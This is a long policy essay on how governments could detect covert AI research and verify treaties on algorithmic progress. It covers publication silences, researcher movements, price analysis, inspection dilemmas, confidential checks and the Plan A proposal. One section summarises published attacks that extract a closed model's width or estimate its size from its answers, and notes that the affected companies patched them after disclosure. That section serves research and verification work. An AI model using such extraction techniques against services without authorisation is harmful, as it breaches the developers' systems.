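| Part of a training recipe | What a copier needs besides a copy of it |
|---|---|
| A formula, or a ratio such as 20 tokens per parameter | almost nothing |
| Code and settings | suitable chips, and time to adapt the code if they differ |
| A filter for training text | access to similar text |
| A method described only in a paper | several attempts by a competent engineer or agent |
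| Keeping a run going on tens of thousands of chips | people who have done it, or the software they wrote |
| Choosing experiments and deciding which results to trust | experienced researchers |

A project that wants to reproduce another developer's model could manage with little from the last row, because that developer has already made most of those choices. It would need a few capable engineers, and fewer as AI agents improve. Overtaking the leaders takes experienced researchers, because it requires choices that nobody has made yet.

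Researchers learn how large training runs behave by working on them. Because these runs are what inspectors can find most easily, a covert project would find it hard to train its own researchers in secret. It could instead hire people who already have the experience, or wait for AI agents that can replace them.

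## Indirect traces: people, prices, publications and model behaviour

Software progress leaves no distinctive trace itself, but the people and companies behind it publish, hire, buy and sell, and outsiders can observe some of that. For example, when a covert project hires experienced researchers, their former colleagues may notice that they have left other work. All of these traces also have innocent explanations, so the value of each one depends on how much more often it appears when somebody is hiding something than when nobody is.

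### The physicist who noticed a silence

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, he noticed that physicists in the United States, Britain and Germany had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, until recently one of the busiest subjects in physics. He concluded that they were working in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin and urged him to "build the uranium bomb without delay".

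Flyorov was right about the Americans, who had been holding back papers on fission since 1940. But he couldn't tell from the silence how far anyone had got. He reported the same silence in Germany, whose project never came close to a bomb. Soviet spies were also sending Moscow reports on Western work, so the government didn't have to rely on his inference alone.

The inference worked because physicists normally published everything. Suppose a reader of the journals starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a large secret project, and that such a project would silence a field 95% of the time. If a field without a secret project goes silent only 5% of the time, the chance of a project, given silence, is

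$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 68\%.$$

If 80% of fields without a secret project are silent anyway, the same calculation gives 12%, and the reader has learned almost nothing.

AI companies are closer to the second case. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, amount of data or length of training for several of the systems that used the most resources. An index of how much developers disclose fell from 58 to 40 in one year, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift, and 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 came without training code. The Information (2026) also reports that the leading companies are publishing less research.

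An analyst who read these figures as Flyorov read the physics journals would have to suspect every leading company. The suspicion would be correct in the sense that they all have unpublished methods, but the analyst couldn't tell from the silence which of them had made an unusual advance, because any company has a commercial reason not to help its competitors. A company may also publish less after a reorganisation. Roughly Daily, citing the Financial Times, notes that Google DeepMind changed strategy and dismantled its AlphaFold team, which did publish.

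A halt in publishing would be more informative if it were limited to a small group. If ten people who regularly wrote about one kind of training method all stopped within a few months while their colleagues kept publishing, company policy would be a less likely explanation. The IAEA already collects and analyses scientific literature as part of its safeguards work, and Scher thinks the same could be done for AI. Monitoring the literature would be most useful against people who break the rules openly, for instance because they believe in publishing.

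A careful project could avoid a gap in its researchers' publications by having them publish on other subjects. Otherwise, the gap would still show up late, because papers often appear months after the work. An agreement banning the research might also make such gaps useless as evidence of cheating, because researchers who complied would stop publishing too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that forbids states to publish banned research or help others do it.

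### How many people would have to disappear

Barnett argues that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. The argument relies on a count by Scher and colleagues, which depends heavily on who qualifies.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory would trust with a huge computing budget | under 150 |
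| People critical to frontier development | hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions to tens of millions |

Scher and colleagues got the figure of 5,000 by adding up the 2,708 contributors named in the reports on six well-known models and then allowing for companies that publish no such list. The smallest figure is one manager's opinion from a 2025 interview.

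If 15% of the 5,000 change jobs each year, there are 750 moves, and a secret project that hired 50 people from this group would hardly stand out. If it hired all 50 from the smallest group, a third of the most sought-after people in the industry would disappear, and every competitor trying to recruit them would notice. The argument is therefore strongest for a project that aims to overtake the leaders, not just to reproduce a known model.

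Researchers also drop out of sight for ordinary reasons, such as retiring or joining start-ups that don't discuss their plans. Aggregate migration figures don't solve this problem. Analytics Drift reports, again from Stanford's data, that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% decline in the last year. Visa rules, pay or politics could cause a change that large, and no one could detect 50 people leaving for a secret laboratory from these figures.

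Governments have kept track of specialists before. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. These scientists wanted a salary and had an incentive to stay in contact. But a state that is breaking an agreement can have its researchers do the secret work for their current employer. A register of jobs wouldn't reveal this, because nobody would change jobs.

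AI systems that do research would weaken the argument further. Copying an AI agent takes no staff from other employers and causes no noticeable absences from conferences. Scher points out that most AI research now requires both human experts and compute, but that it will require only compute once AI systems are capable enough. Inspectors would then have to look for the chips that run the agents. Scher sees one advantage, since people would have fewer legal and moral objections to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers.

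### What a price reveals

When a company releases a model, outsiders can see its price and how fast it answers. To produce each token, the chips have to read the weights in use from memory, so a smaller model is usually faster and cheaper to run. If a new model is as capable as an older one but faster and cheaper, its developer may have found better methods.

In late 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second for each user and cost $10 per million output tokens. The older GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. An advanced chip rented for about $3 an hour. At GPT-4o's price, the chip had to produce 300,000 tokens an hour to cover its rent, or 83 a second across all the users it served. Erdil (2024) used a more detailed version of this calculation in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. He guessed that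 GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, roughly an eighth as many as GPT-4, but warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

Even a correct estimate of a model's size wouldn't prove that OpenAI's training had become more efficient. Erdil gives several reasons why models shrank, including that demand for AI services grew sharply after ChatGPT. Companies responded by training smaller models on much more text, which saves money on every answer but can take more training compute for the same capability. An outsider who sees only the low price could mistake this for a gain in training efficiency.

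A price also depends on things unrelated to software. It is roughly the company's markup multiplied by the cost of a chip-hour and the number of chip-hours needed per million tokens. The table shows three ways a price of $10 could fall to $2, assuming the markup starts at four times cost.

| What changed | Markup | Cost of a chip-hour | Chip-hours per million tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
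| Starting point | 4× | $3 | 0.83 | $10 |
| Only the software | 4× | $3 | 0.17 | $2 |
| Only the markup, so that the company sells at a loss | 0.8× | $3 | 0.83 | $2 |
| Competition, hardware and software | 2× | $2 | 0.50 | $2 |

Customers see the same price in all three rows, even though software became five times more efficient in the second, did not become more efficient in the third, and became 1.7 times more efficient in the last.

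In August 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, according to N47's *The AI price collapse has only just begun* (2026). This single fivefold cut was as large as the slowest yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues found. OpenAI also began to offer another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, with no change in its intelligence. Someone who estimated Sol's size from its speed could therefore get two very different answers.

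Gundlach and colleagues corrected for competition and cheaper hardware, but they needed open-weight models to do it. In their data, the price of closed models that scored between 40% and 60% on a science benchmark dropped suddenly, while the price of open-weight models of the same quality did not, which is a sign of competition. Prices occasionally rose, usually because a cheap hosting company had stopped offering an old model. Nobody can use the same method to separate the effects of markup and software on the price of a single closed model.

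After these corrections, only efficiency in running models remains, and it has several sources. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* lists distillation, better serving software and training models to reason more briefly. Anthropic, for instance, made Claude's reasoning considerably less wordy after Sonnet 3.7. Better serving software would cut the price without reducing the compute needed to train the next model.

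A company that wanted to hide an efficient model could charge more than it needs to and serve the model slowly. It would earn a larger profit on each answer but might lose customers.

### What a closed model's answers reveal

Users can also learn something about a model's design from its output. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, it found the width, which is the number of values that the model passes from one layer to the next. A model turns these values into a score for every token it could produce next. There are far more tokens than values, so the number of independent ways the scores can vary equals the width.

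The width indicates a model's rough size but not how the developer trained it. Carlini and colleagues informed the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the technique or make it more expensive. Companies can close this sort of leak once they know about it, usually by returning less information with each answer.

Later studies have therefore used only the text of the answers. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tested how well models could continue passages from famous works such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Almost every developer's training data contain these works, and larger models remember them better. Nikolić calibrated the test on 19 open-weight models of known size, then used it to estimate minimum sizes for 21 closed ones. Nikolić's motive was close to an inspector's. Without knowing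 a model's size, nobody can tell whether it does well because of better algorithms, better data or more parameters.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure, to estimate how many parameters models have. A model can't work out the year a provincial university opened, so to answer correctly it must have stored the fact, which takes parameters. The study's first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers signing as Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis and found that Li's scoring gave small models scores that were too high, contrary to the paper's description. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion and made the error range much wider. Benjamin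 and Lawrence don't trust the new estimate either, because such a large change mainly shows how sensitive the method is.

Li's current version uses simpler scoring, drops 89 of the questions and reports ranges that extend about threefold in each direction. One result held up in every check that Benjamin and Lawrence tried. Among open-weight models of the same size, recall of obscure facts did not improve between 2023 and April 2026, although scores on tests of skill such as programming often rose sharply. Better methods don't seem to affect this recall, so an inspector could use it to estimate a model's size. A model that remembers facts like a small model but reasons like a much larger one has probably benefited from better software, which includes distillation.

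That would still leave the training compute unknown, because it depends on the amount of training text as much as on the model's size. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 95 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio, so two models of the same size could differ that much in training compute. An inspector checking whether a model's capability was higher than expected for its training compute would need the developer's records, or some other evidence of how long the training took.

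A model's answers may be better evidence of its ancestry than of its efficiency. Li found that models with shared weights tend to give the same wrong answers about rare facts, and used this to distinguish them from models trained from scratch. Benjamin and Lawrence didn't check this finding. If it is correct, a government could use it to investigate whether somebody had copied a model's weights. It would be much less help in detecting a copied recipe, because applying the recipe to a new model produces new weights.

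All these tests rely on the developer not trying to defeat them. A model that refuses many questions will look smaller than it is, so Li treats the size estimates for such models as minimums. A developer can avoid the tests altogether by not giving outsiders access to the model.

### Purchases of data and practice environments

Developers buy training material as well as chips. Specialists write some of it, such as worked solutions to chemistry problems. To train AI agents, developers also need practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent attempts a task and a program checks the result. An environment might contain a copy of an online shop with a fault in its code, and reward the agent for fixing it.

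These purchases can leave contracts, invoices and outside specialists who know what they wrote. They also happen early, because the developer needs the material before training. An outsider who learned of a large order for chip design environments would have good reason to think that the buyer wanted a model with that skill. But the outsider would learn much more about the subject of the training than about the method. The buyer might have no new method, or might want the tasks for testing a model it already has.

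Scher and Thiergart expect covert AI projects to leave a substantial money trail, mainly from purchases of hardware such as chips and data centre components, and consider it highly feasible for intelligence agencies to follow it. Cheap research would leave less of a trail. A server with eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 of these chips cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so eight cost around $250,000, which many companies spend on computers without attracting attention.

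Developers can also avoid buying data more easily than they can avoid buying chips. They can have their own staff write the examples, or generate them with a model they already own. As models get better at writing training material and building environments, the absence of a large data order will become weaker evidence that no development is under way.

### People who talk

Someone inside a project can reveal things that no outside measurement can, including the method itself and when the developer started using it. Scher therefore expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of detecting covert projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that national intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation, and that states with weak agencies could rely on the agencies of stronger states.

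The chance that somebody talks depends on how many people know. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each person independently has a 1% chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 63% for a project of 100 people but less than 10% for a project of ten. The true figures could be much lower, because people influence each other and a government would choose staff who seemed loyal. The difference between the two projects matters more than either number. If ten people with enough AI agents could do the work of 100, the project would have far fewer potential informants and need far fewer recruits.

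Governments can try to raise $p$ by rewarding and protecting whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects for the financial crimes they report, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that AI whistleblowers and their families might also need asylum. Scher and colleagues think some insiders would come forward because they themselves feared superintelligent AI, but concede that a state might see rewards as paying its citizens to betray it.

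Intelligence from member states helped the IAEA investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and the agency requested a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about plutonium production. In both cases inspectors could in principle check the tip against physical evidence, whereas a tip about an AI training method would lead them to files. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search may well find records, but only if inspectors arrive before someone deletes them.

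Informants can also be mistaken or have motives of their own. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British agencies reported stocks of banned weapons that inspectors never found. A false report about a training method would be hard to disprove, because an accused state can't show that its engineers don't know something. Secrecy also makes honest reports less likely. If a project gives each person only a small part of the work, most may never realise they have anything to report.

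Court cases sometimes make internal documents public, since a judge can order a company to hand them over, but usually late. In Linwei Ding's case, almost four years passed between the first copying of Google's files and the jury's verdict. A company that sues over a stolen method also has good reason to ask the court to seal the details, so the public may learn that a valuable method exists without learning what it is. A state laboratory that no one can sue would leave no court record.

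### Ranking the traces

Several weak traces together can be stronger evidence than any one of them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that a laboratory is hiding an important advance, then finds three traces, each twice as likely to appear if the laboratory is hiding one as if it isn't. If the traces are independent, the probability rises to 14%. But traces often share an innocent cause. A new start-up with an ordinary commercial product may hire well-known researchers, stop them from publishing and buy a lot of training data.

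The table lists the traces roughly from earliest to latest. Most depend on a model's release or on access to people and records. Publications and researchers' movements are the main exceptions, but neither reveals much about what the researchers have found.

| Trace | When it appears | How specific it is to a software advance | If the model is never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | at any time, possibly before the work starts | high, if the source understands the work | survives, but needs access to insiders or their communications |
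| Movements of researchers | as the project recruits | low | survives, but weakens as AI does more of the research |
| Purchases of data and environments | before training | medium for the subject, low for the method | survives if the project buys from outside and investigators can see the records |
| Silence in publications | months after secret work begins | low, because most leading developers are already secretive | survives |
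| Capability above what compute predicts | once somebody can test the model | low to medium | lost, unless inspectors can test the model and check its compute |
| Price and speed | at release | low | lost |
| Answers to outside queries | after release | medium for size, low for the method | lost |
| Court filings | often years later | high at best, but courts may seal the details | survives only if somebody sues or prosecutes |

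## Treaty proposals and expert estimates: how they deal with research that cannot be seen

Instruments can't detect a training method from outside, so a government that wants to check another country's AI research has to send people to read code, notes and experiment records. The country that lets them in shows its most valuable secrets to a rival. Treaty proposals differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

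### The inspection dilemma

Political scientists have studied the same problem with ordinary weapons. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit it. The usual explanation for why they rarely do is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Monitoring could remove that fear, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) concludes that monitoring is itself the obstacle, because it has to reveal enough to catch a cheat without making the monitored state easier to attack. Sometimes no level of access does both, and then no deal is possible.

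Their model gives a condition for when a state would rather comply than cheat. Suppose that secret arming costs the state $k$ and has a chance $\lambda$ of succeeding in a given period. Success leaves the state better off by $G$ than if the deal had collapsed. $S$ is what the deal saves the two sides together, and so the most that the rival can offer for compliance. If an attempt doesn't succeed at once, monitoring catches it with probability $\tau$. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the state complies if

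$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k.$$

The left side is a cheater's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. With $k = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $G = 50$ and $S = 20$, the right side is 4, and the deal holds if monitoring has at least an 11% chance of catching an attempt to cheat.

The model includes the first $\lambda$ because it assumes that everyone learns immediately when a state has succeeded in arming. A state that found a better training method could keep it secret and continue to benefit from the deal. The first $\lambda$ then drops out, and with the same numbers the required chance of detection doubles to 22%. Secret research on algorithms therefore requires better monitoring than secret arming does, although there is much less to monitor.

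Inspections can raise $\tau$, but states have often refused them. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It wasn't hiding weapons, but its refusal made it look as if it was. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the construction of large warships, which spies could verify without anybody's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. AI training methods are poorly suited to this kind of agreement, since spies may miss them and inspectors would see everything.

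### What an inspector takes home

Daley applies the argument to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To confirm that a run stayed below that size, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how fast the country can mobilise computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

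Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring channel should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what else got out. Daley says it is conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. Without filterability, fear of spying leads a country to release less data, which raises more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI makes the problem worse, because a rival could work out the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments from a series of harmless-looking reports.

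Daley is writing about inspections of computing power, which expose secrets only as a by-product, whereas an inspector of methods has to examine the secrets themselves. An inspector who counts warheads can't take one home, and even if he learned something about the design, his government would still need the plutonium. But an inspector who understands a training method well enough to judge whether it is allowed has acquired it, because methods are nonrival. If his government already has chips, it can start using the method as soon as he gets back. A proper inspection would be enough for Developer B in the earlier example to triple its effective chips.

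Catching a violation also spreads the forbidden method. If Chinese auditors find one in an American laboratory, both governments then have the method, and neither can prove that it isn't using it. Inspectors from a neutral body would help somewhat, but they would also remember what they saw, and people who can judge frontier training code have usually worked for a developer.

### What confidential checks could settle

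Cryptography can partly solve this problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else about it. A chip with suitable security features could sign a report on its own use without disclosing the training process. A checker can use these tools to answer precise questions about what a developer has submitted, and the table gives some examples.

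| What the developer submits | What a confidential check might confirm | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A model | these exact weights reached a certain score on agreed tests | how the developer trained it |
| A training run | the declared chips performed no more than the permitted number of operations | runs on chips that nobody declared |
| Training data | none of the text matches a list of forbidden files | rewritten versions of the same text |
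| Code | the program uses only methods on an approved list | ideas that nobody has put into a submitted program |

For models and training runs, this would solve much of the dilemma, since the inspector learns little beyond a yes or no. It works less well for code, because a program can only look for a forbidden method that somebody has defined, which is impossible for methods that haven't been discovered. An approved list avoids that problem by treating everything new as suspect, including harmless improvements.

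Even yes-or-no answers reveal information if the inspector can keep asking questions. Ten answers are enough to identify any whole number between 1 and 1,000, so they would be enough to reveal the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. Daley therefore wants designers to test how much information leaks under repeated queries. Recent work has reduced leakage in six narrowly defined tasks, but Daley doesn't think this shows that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a state.

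The bottom row of the table is the hardest to deal with. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges for AI agreements. Finding one hidden server would prove that a country is doing secret research, but no number of clean reports would prove that it isn't.

Opponents of an agreement can exploit this doubt. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. According to Daley, the technique was real, but opponents assumed it would be easy and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Anyone who wants to defeat an AI agreement will always be able to mention an undiscovered algorithm, and experts can't use geology or construction costs to judge how plausible it is,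 as they could with the cavity.

### Thresholds, approved methods and interviews

One response is to leave out small-scale research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips and separate devices attached to them, but only for activities that use thousands of advanced chips. This limit is sensible given what instruments can do, but it excludes experiments as small as those behind the transformer. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress as a core difficulty but also focus mostly on chips.

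The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues tries to cover both. The United States and China would lead a coalition that applies these rules to training runs:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | prohibited |
| Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | needs approval and monitoring |
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | no approval or monitoring |

DeepSeek's R1, at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, would be four times the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They set the thresholds low because they think setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low, and they let the coalition change the limits later.

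Because software progress would undermine any fixed threshold within years, the agreement also restricts research. It bans work that advances towards superintelligence, including making training more efficient, and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. Auditors might also be based permanently in companies that used to do such research. OpenAI, for example, could keep selling products based on existing models while a few American and Chinese auditors made sure it did nothing else. American nuclear power plants already have two resident government inspectors each.

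The agreement's list of approved methods would apply to training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP. Developers would hand over their code, and a program could check it for methods that aren't on the list. Around two thirds of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less than $10^{22}$ FLOP to discover, so the check would miss most discoveries. It would catch people who tried to confirm a discovery at larger scale on monitored chips. This would hinder work on methods whose benefit is hard to see in small experiments.

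The team behind the agreement admits that it has no workable definition of restricted research yet. For example, a search company that finds a better way to remove junk from web pages has also found a better way to filter training text, and an interviewer would have to decide whether that work is restricted. In what one member calls a gut estimate, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on them. If that is right, a threshold that would have lasted two years would last six. The large benefit of monitoring those 500 people would disappear if AI systems could do the research without them.

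Years into such an agreement, nobody outside a covert project would know what the project could do. The coalition could estimate this by giving a closely supervised project as many chips as it thinks a cheat might have and seeing how far that project gets. The team has mixed feelings about this idea because the supervised project might itself produce a dangerous system and would discover methods that could leak.

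### What governments could undo later

Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, asks which developments would take away governments' ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Six of the fifteen ratings are relevant to the choice between controlling chips and controlling research.

| Development | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|
| Somebody defeats the monitoring of chips | reversible |
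| States refuse international verification | reversible |
| Governments lose track of existing chips | difficult |
| Restrictions on research fail | difficult |
| Algorithmic progress continues | almost impossible |
| A new kind of AI needs far less computing power | almost impossible |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but their order is easy to defend. A government that has lost track of chips can still look for them, and a broken monitoring device can be replaced. Restrictions on research can also resume after a failure, but whatever researchers learned in the meantime stays known.

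Barnett suggests keeping a register of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Researchers could escape this by moving to a country that won't cooperate. Classified programmes are a harder problem, because a state may refuse to let foreign inspectors into them whether or not they contain any AI research. An honest state that refused would look the same as one that was cheating, as Iraq did. Barnett takes some encouragement from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But those inspectors were looking at missiles, which are harder to hide than research that people can carry in their heads.

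### Publishing the methods

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, took the opposite approach. Its scenario AI 2040 describes Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that would make nearly all AI research public. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the scenario assumes an America that "makes only good choices" while everyone else behaves naturally. The scenario is meant as a floor against which people can measure other plans.

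The group compares four options. The percentages are its "very rough" best guesses about how much of new algorithmic progress would leak.

| Option | Who and what can leave the research site | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | researchers, and nearly all code and experiment records | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | researchers, and reports that both governments have approved | 47% |
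| Algorithmic security | finished weights only, while researchers and auditors stay inside | 14% |
| Halt to large-scale research | nothing new to leak | no estimate |

In the first three options, finished weights also go to separate, secure data centres, where people can use the models but not copy them.

Total research transparency relies on weights being much larger than methods. Data centres doing the research would keep weights and some of the training data in a database that no person can open. Everything else, including code and the AI systems' written reasoning, would go into a second database, whose contents anyone could request. All outgoing traffic would share a limit of about one megabyte a second, and the public would get a copy of everything sent. At that speed, 1,000 lines of code take a twentieth of a second to leave, and a terabyte of weights takes 11.6 days. A thief who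 hid the weights in 1% of the traffic would need more than three years to get them out.

The group set the first figure at 67% rather than 100%, even though the limit does nothing to hold back methods, because some progress consists of very large datasets, which would stay inside. At the other extreme, it estimates that 14% would still leak if everyone were locked in. The group's members say they are not security experts and would like such experts to make their own forecasts. No measurement supports any of the three figures, so readers shouldn't rely much on the difference between 67% and 47%. The order is more believable, because researchers who go home in the evening can remember what they worked on.

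If filtering would keep so little secret, its benefit is small compared with what is lost by not publishing. The group thinks protecting algorithms from the most capable state attackers is "incredibly difficult", and that bad regulation is a bigger danger than covert projects. Publication would let outside experts check a company's safety claims, whereas regulators now have to rely largely on the company's own staff. Many more people would also read the records, making it hard for a cheat to predict what they might notice.

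Publication would weaken the motive for research as well. A company that must immediately share any better algorithm it finds gains no lead from it, so it has less reason to look for one. The policy would deliberately use the effect Arrow worried about, that companies do less research when others can use the results without paying. It may work less well than the group hopes, because leakage can also encourage research, as Cohen and Levinthal found. However, the firms they described could still profit from what they learned.

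The group's main defence against leaks is to have fewer new methods to leak. Both governments would see all the research, agree on what to ban, and push companies to get most of their improvement from larger training runs. A small calculation shows why this could work. Take the percentages as shares of progress on a logarithmic scale. If developers improve their methods tenfold and 14% of that progress leaks, a covert project's effective compute grows by a factor of $10^{0.14}$, or 1.4. If they publish everything but improve their methods only twofold, 67% of the progress reaches the covert project, and the factor is $2^{0.67}$, or 1.6. Slow progress in the open would therefore help a covert project about as much as fast progress in secret, and it would be far easier to inspect.

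A twofold limit on software progress is much harder to enforce than to set. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* defends the plan as largely market-based, with tradable permits for several activities, but concedes that limits on algorithmic progress are more difficult to set up this way. A regulator can issue permits for chips because it can count them, but it would have to measure training efficiency to do the same there, and the estimates Barnett cites for its growth range from 3 to 60 times a year.

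Some critics think the plan gives away too much and want to forbid researchers from telling each other about advances at all. They fear that somebody will publish a method so efficient that dangerous AI can run on modest hardware, and that controls on large clusters would then stop mattering. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden leaps of this kind, working with far less compute than the leaders use, have been rare. Their rarity is reassuring for any single year, but less so for a treaty that has to last decades. Secrecy also has a weakness, because if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories to enforce it, both governments would learn of any such method, and each could use it without telling the other.

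### How much compute a covert project could hide

A leaked method is useful only to somebody with chips, so Plan A also depends on how many chips a cheat could keep. The AI Futures Project considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could end up with 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

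A small share of the world's computing power can still be a lot of hardware. In one branch of the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029, and a covert project has 500,000, or 0.25%. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would cap training runs at $10^{24}$ FLOP, which those 500,000 chips could complete in under an hour and a half. A member of that agreement's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape its inspectors. Even 10,000 could complete the same run in three days. A covert project would therefore be constrained much more by its number of chips than by the limit on training runs, which binds only people whose chips are monitored.

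Both estimates are forecasts about an agreement that doesn't exist, but chip smuggling provides some real evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them. So hundreds of thousands of chips can get past export controls, and several years later the high end of the estimate is still more than five times the low end. Hiding chips from a treaty would probably be harder, because China had never promised to declare its chips, and the smuggled ones didn't have to stay hidden once they were in the country.

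### Limiting algorithms or limiting chips

Plan A slows software progress and lets computing power grow because methods, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues instead that we should stop building chips and let software improve slowly.

Suppose legitimate developers increase their effective compute a hundredfold, either with more chips or with better methods. The leak estimates allow a rough comparison of what a covert project with a fixed stock of hidden chips would gain in each case. The figures below again treat the percentages as shares on a logarithmic scale.

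| Source of the hundredfold increase | Covert project's gain |
|---|---|
| More chips, same methods | none |
| Better methods, published | 22× |
| Better methods, filtered | 8.7× |
| Better methods, with researchers locked in | 1.9× |

On these figures, Plan A is clearly better at staying ahead of covert projects. Davidson accepts that software would leak and calls this a big drawback of his alternative. He suggests improving security and favoring methods that help only large projects or run badly on other people's hardware. The transformer offers some support for favoring methods that suit large projects, since its advantage grew with scale. But it also helped small projects, and researchers can't choose in advance which kind of method they will discover.

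Davidson's objection to Plan A concerns what happens if the deal collapses. By his reading of the plan, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. All that capacity would be waiting for somebody to use it for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. He calls it dry tinder. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes such an explosion about five times faster. Four tenfold increases then make it

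$$5^4 = 625$$

times faster, so that what would have taken a year takes about 14 hours. The published but forbidden methods add to the danger, because a government that broke the deal could start using all of them at once.

The 625 is one guess, five, raised to the fourth power. If each tenfold increase made the process three times faster instead of five, the total would be 81, and the year would shrink to four and a half days. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that researchers wait for things other than compute. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips won't speed it up. This is a good reason to doubt the figure of 14 hours, though an explosion that took a month would still leave governments very little time to respond.

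Plan A relies on deterrence. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily reach them, and their chips would stop working without regular permission from the rival. If one country cheated, the other would destroy its data centres. Forethought doubts that a government would do this, because the cheat would probably retaliate and both economies would suffer enormous damage. The AI Futures Project concedes that a version of the plan that mainly limited compute would be easier to enforce.

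The two sides also disagree about which kind of progress is safer in itself. Bigger models can keep reasoning in text that people can read, whereas some more efficient designs would reason in numbers that nobody can follow. Davidson agrees that this is an important advantage of adding chips. He is unsure which approach is safer overall, but would start by limiting chips because that decision is easier to change. Building more chips later would take a while, but getting rid of excess chips would mean destroying hugely valuable property.

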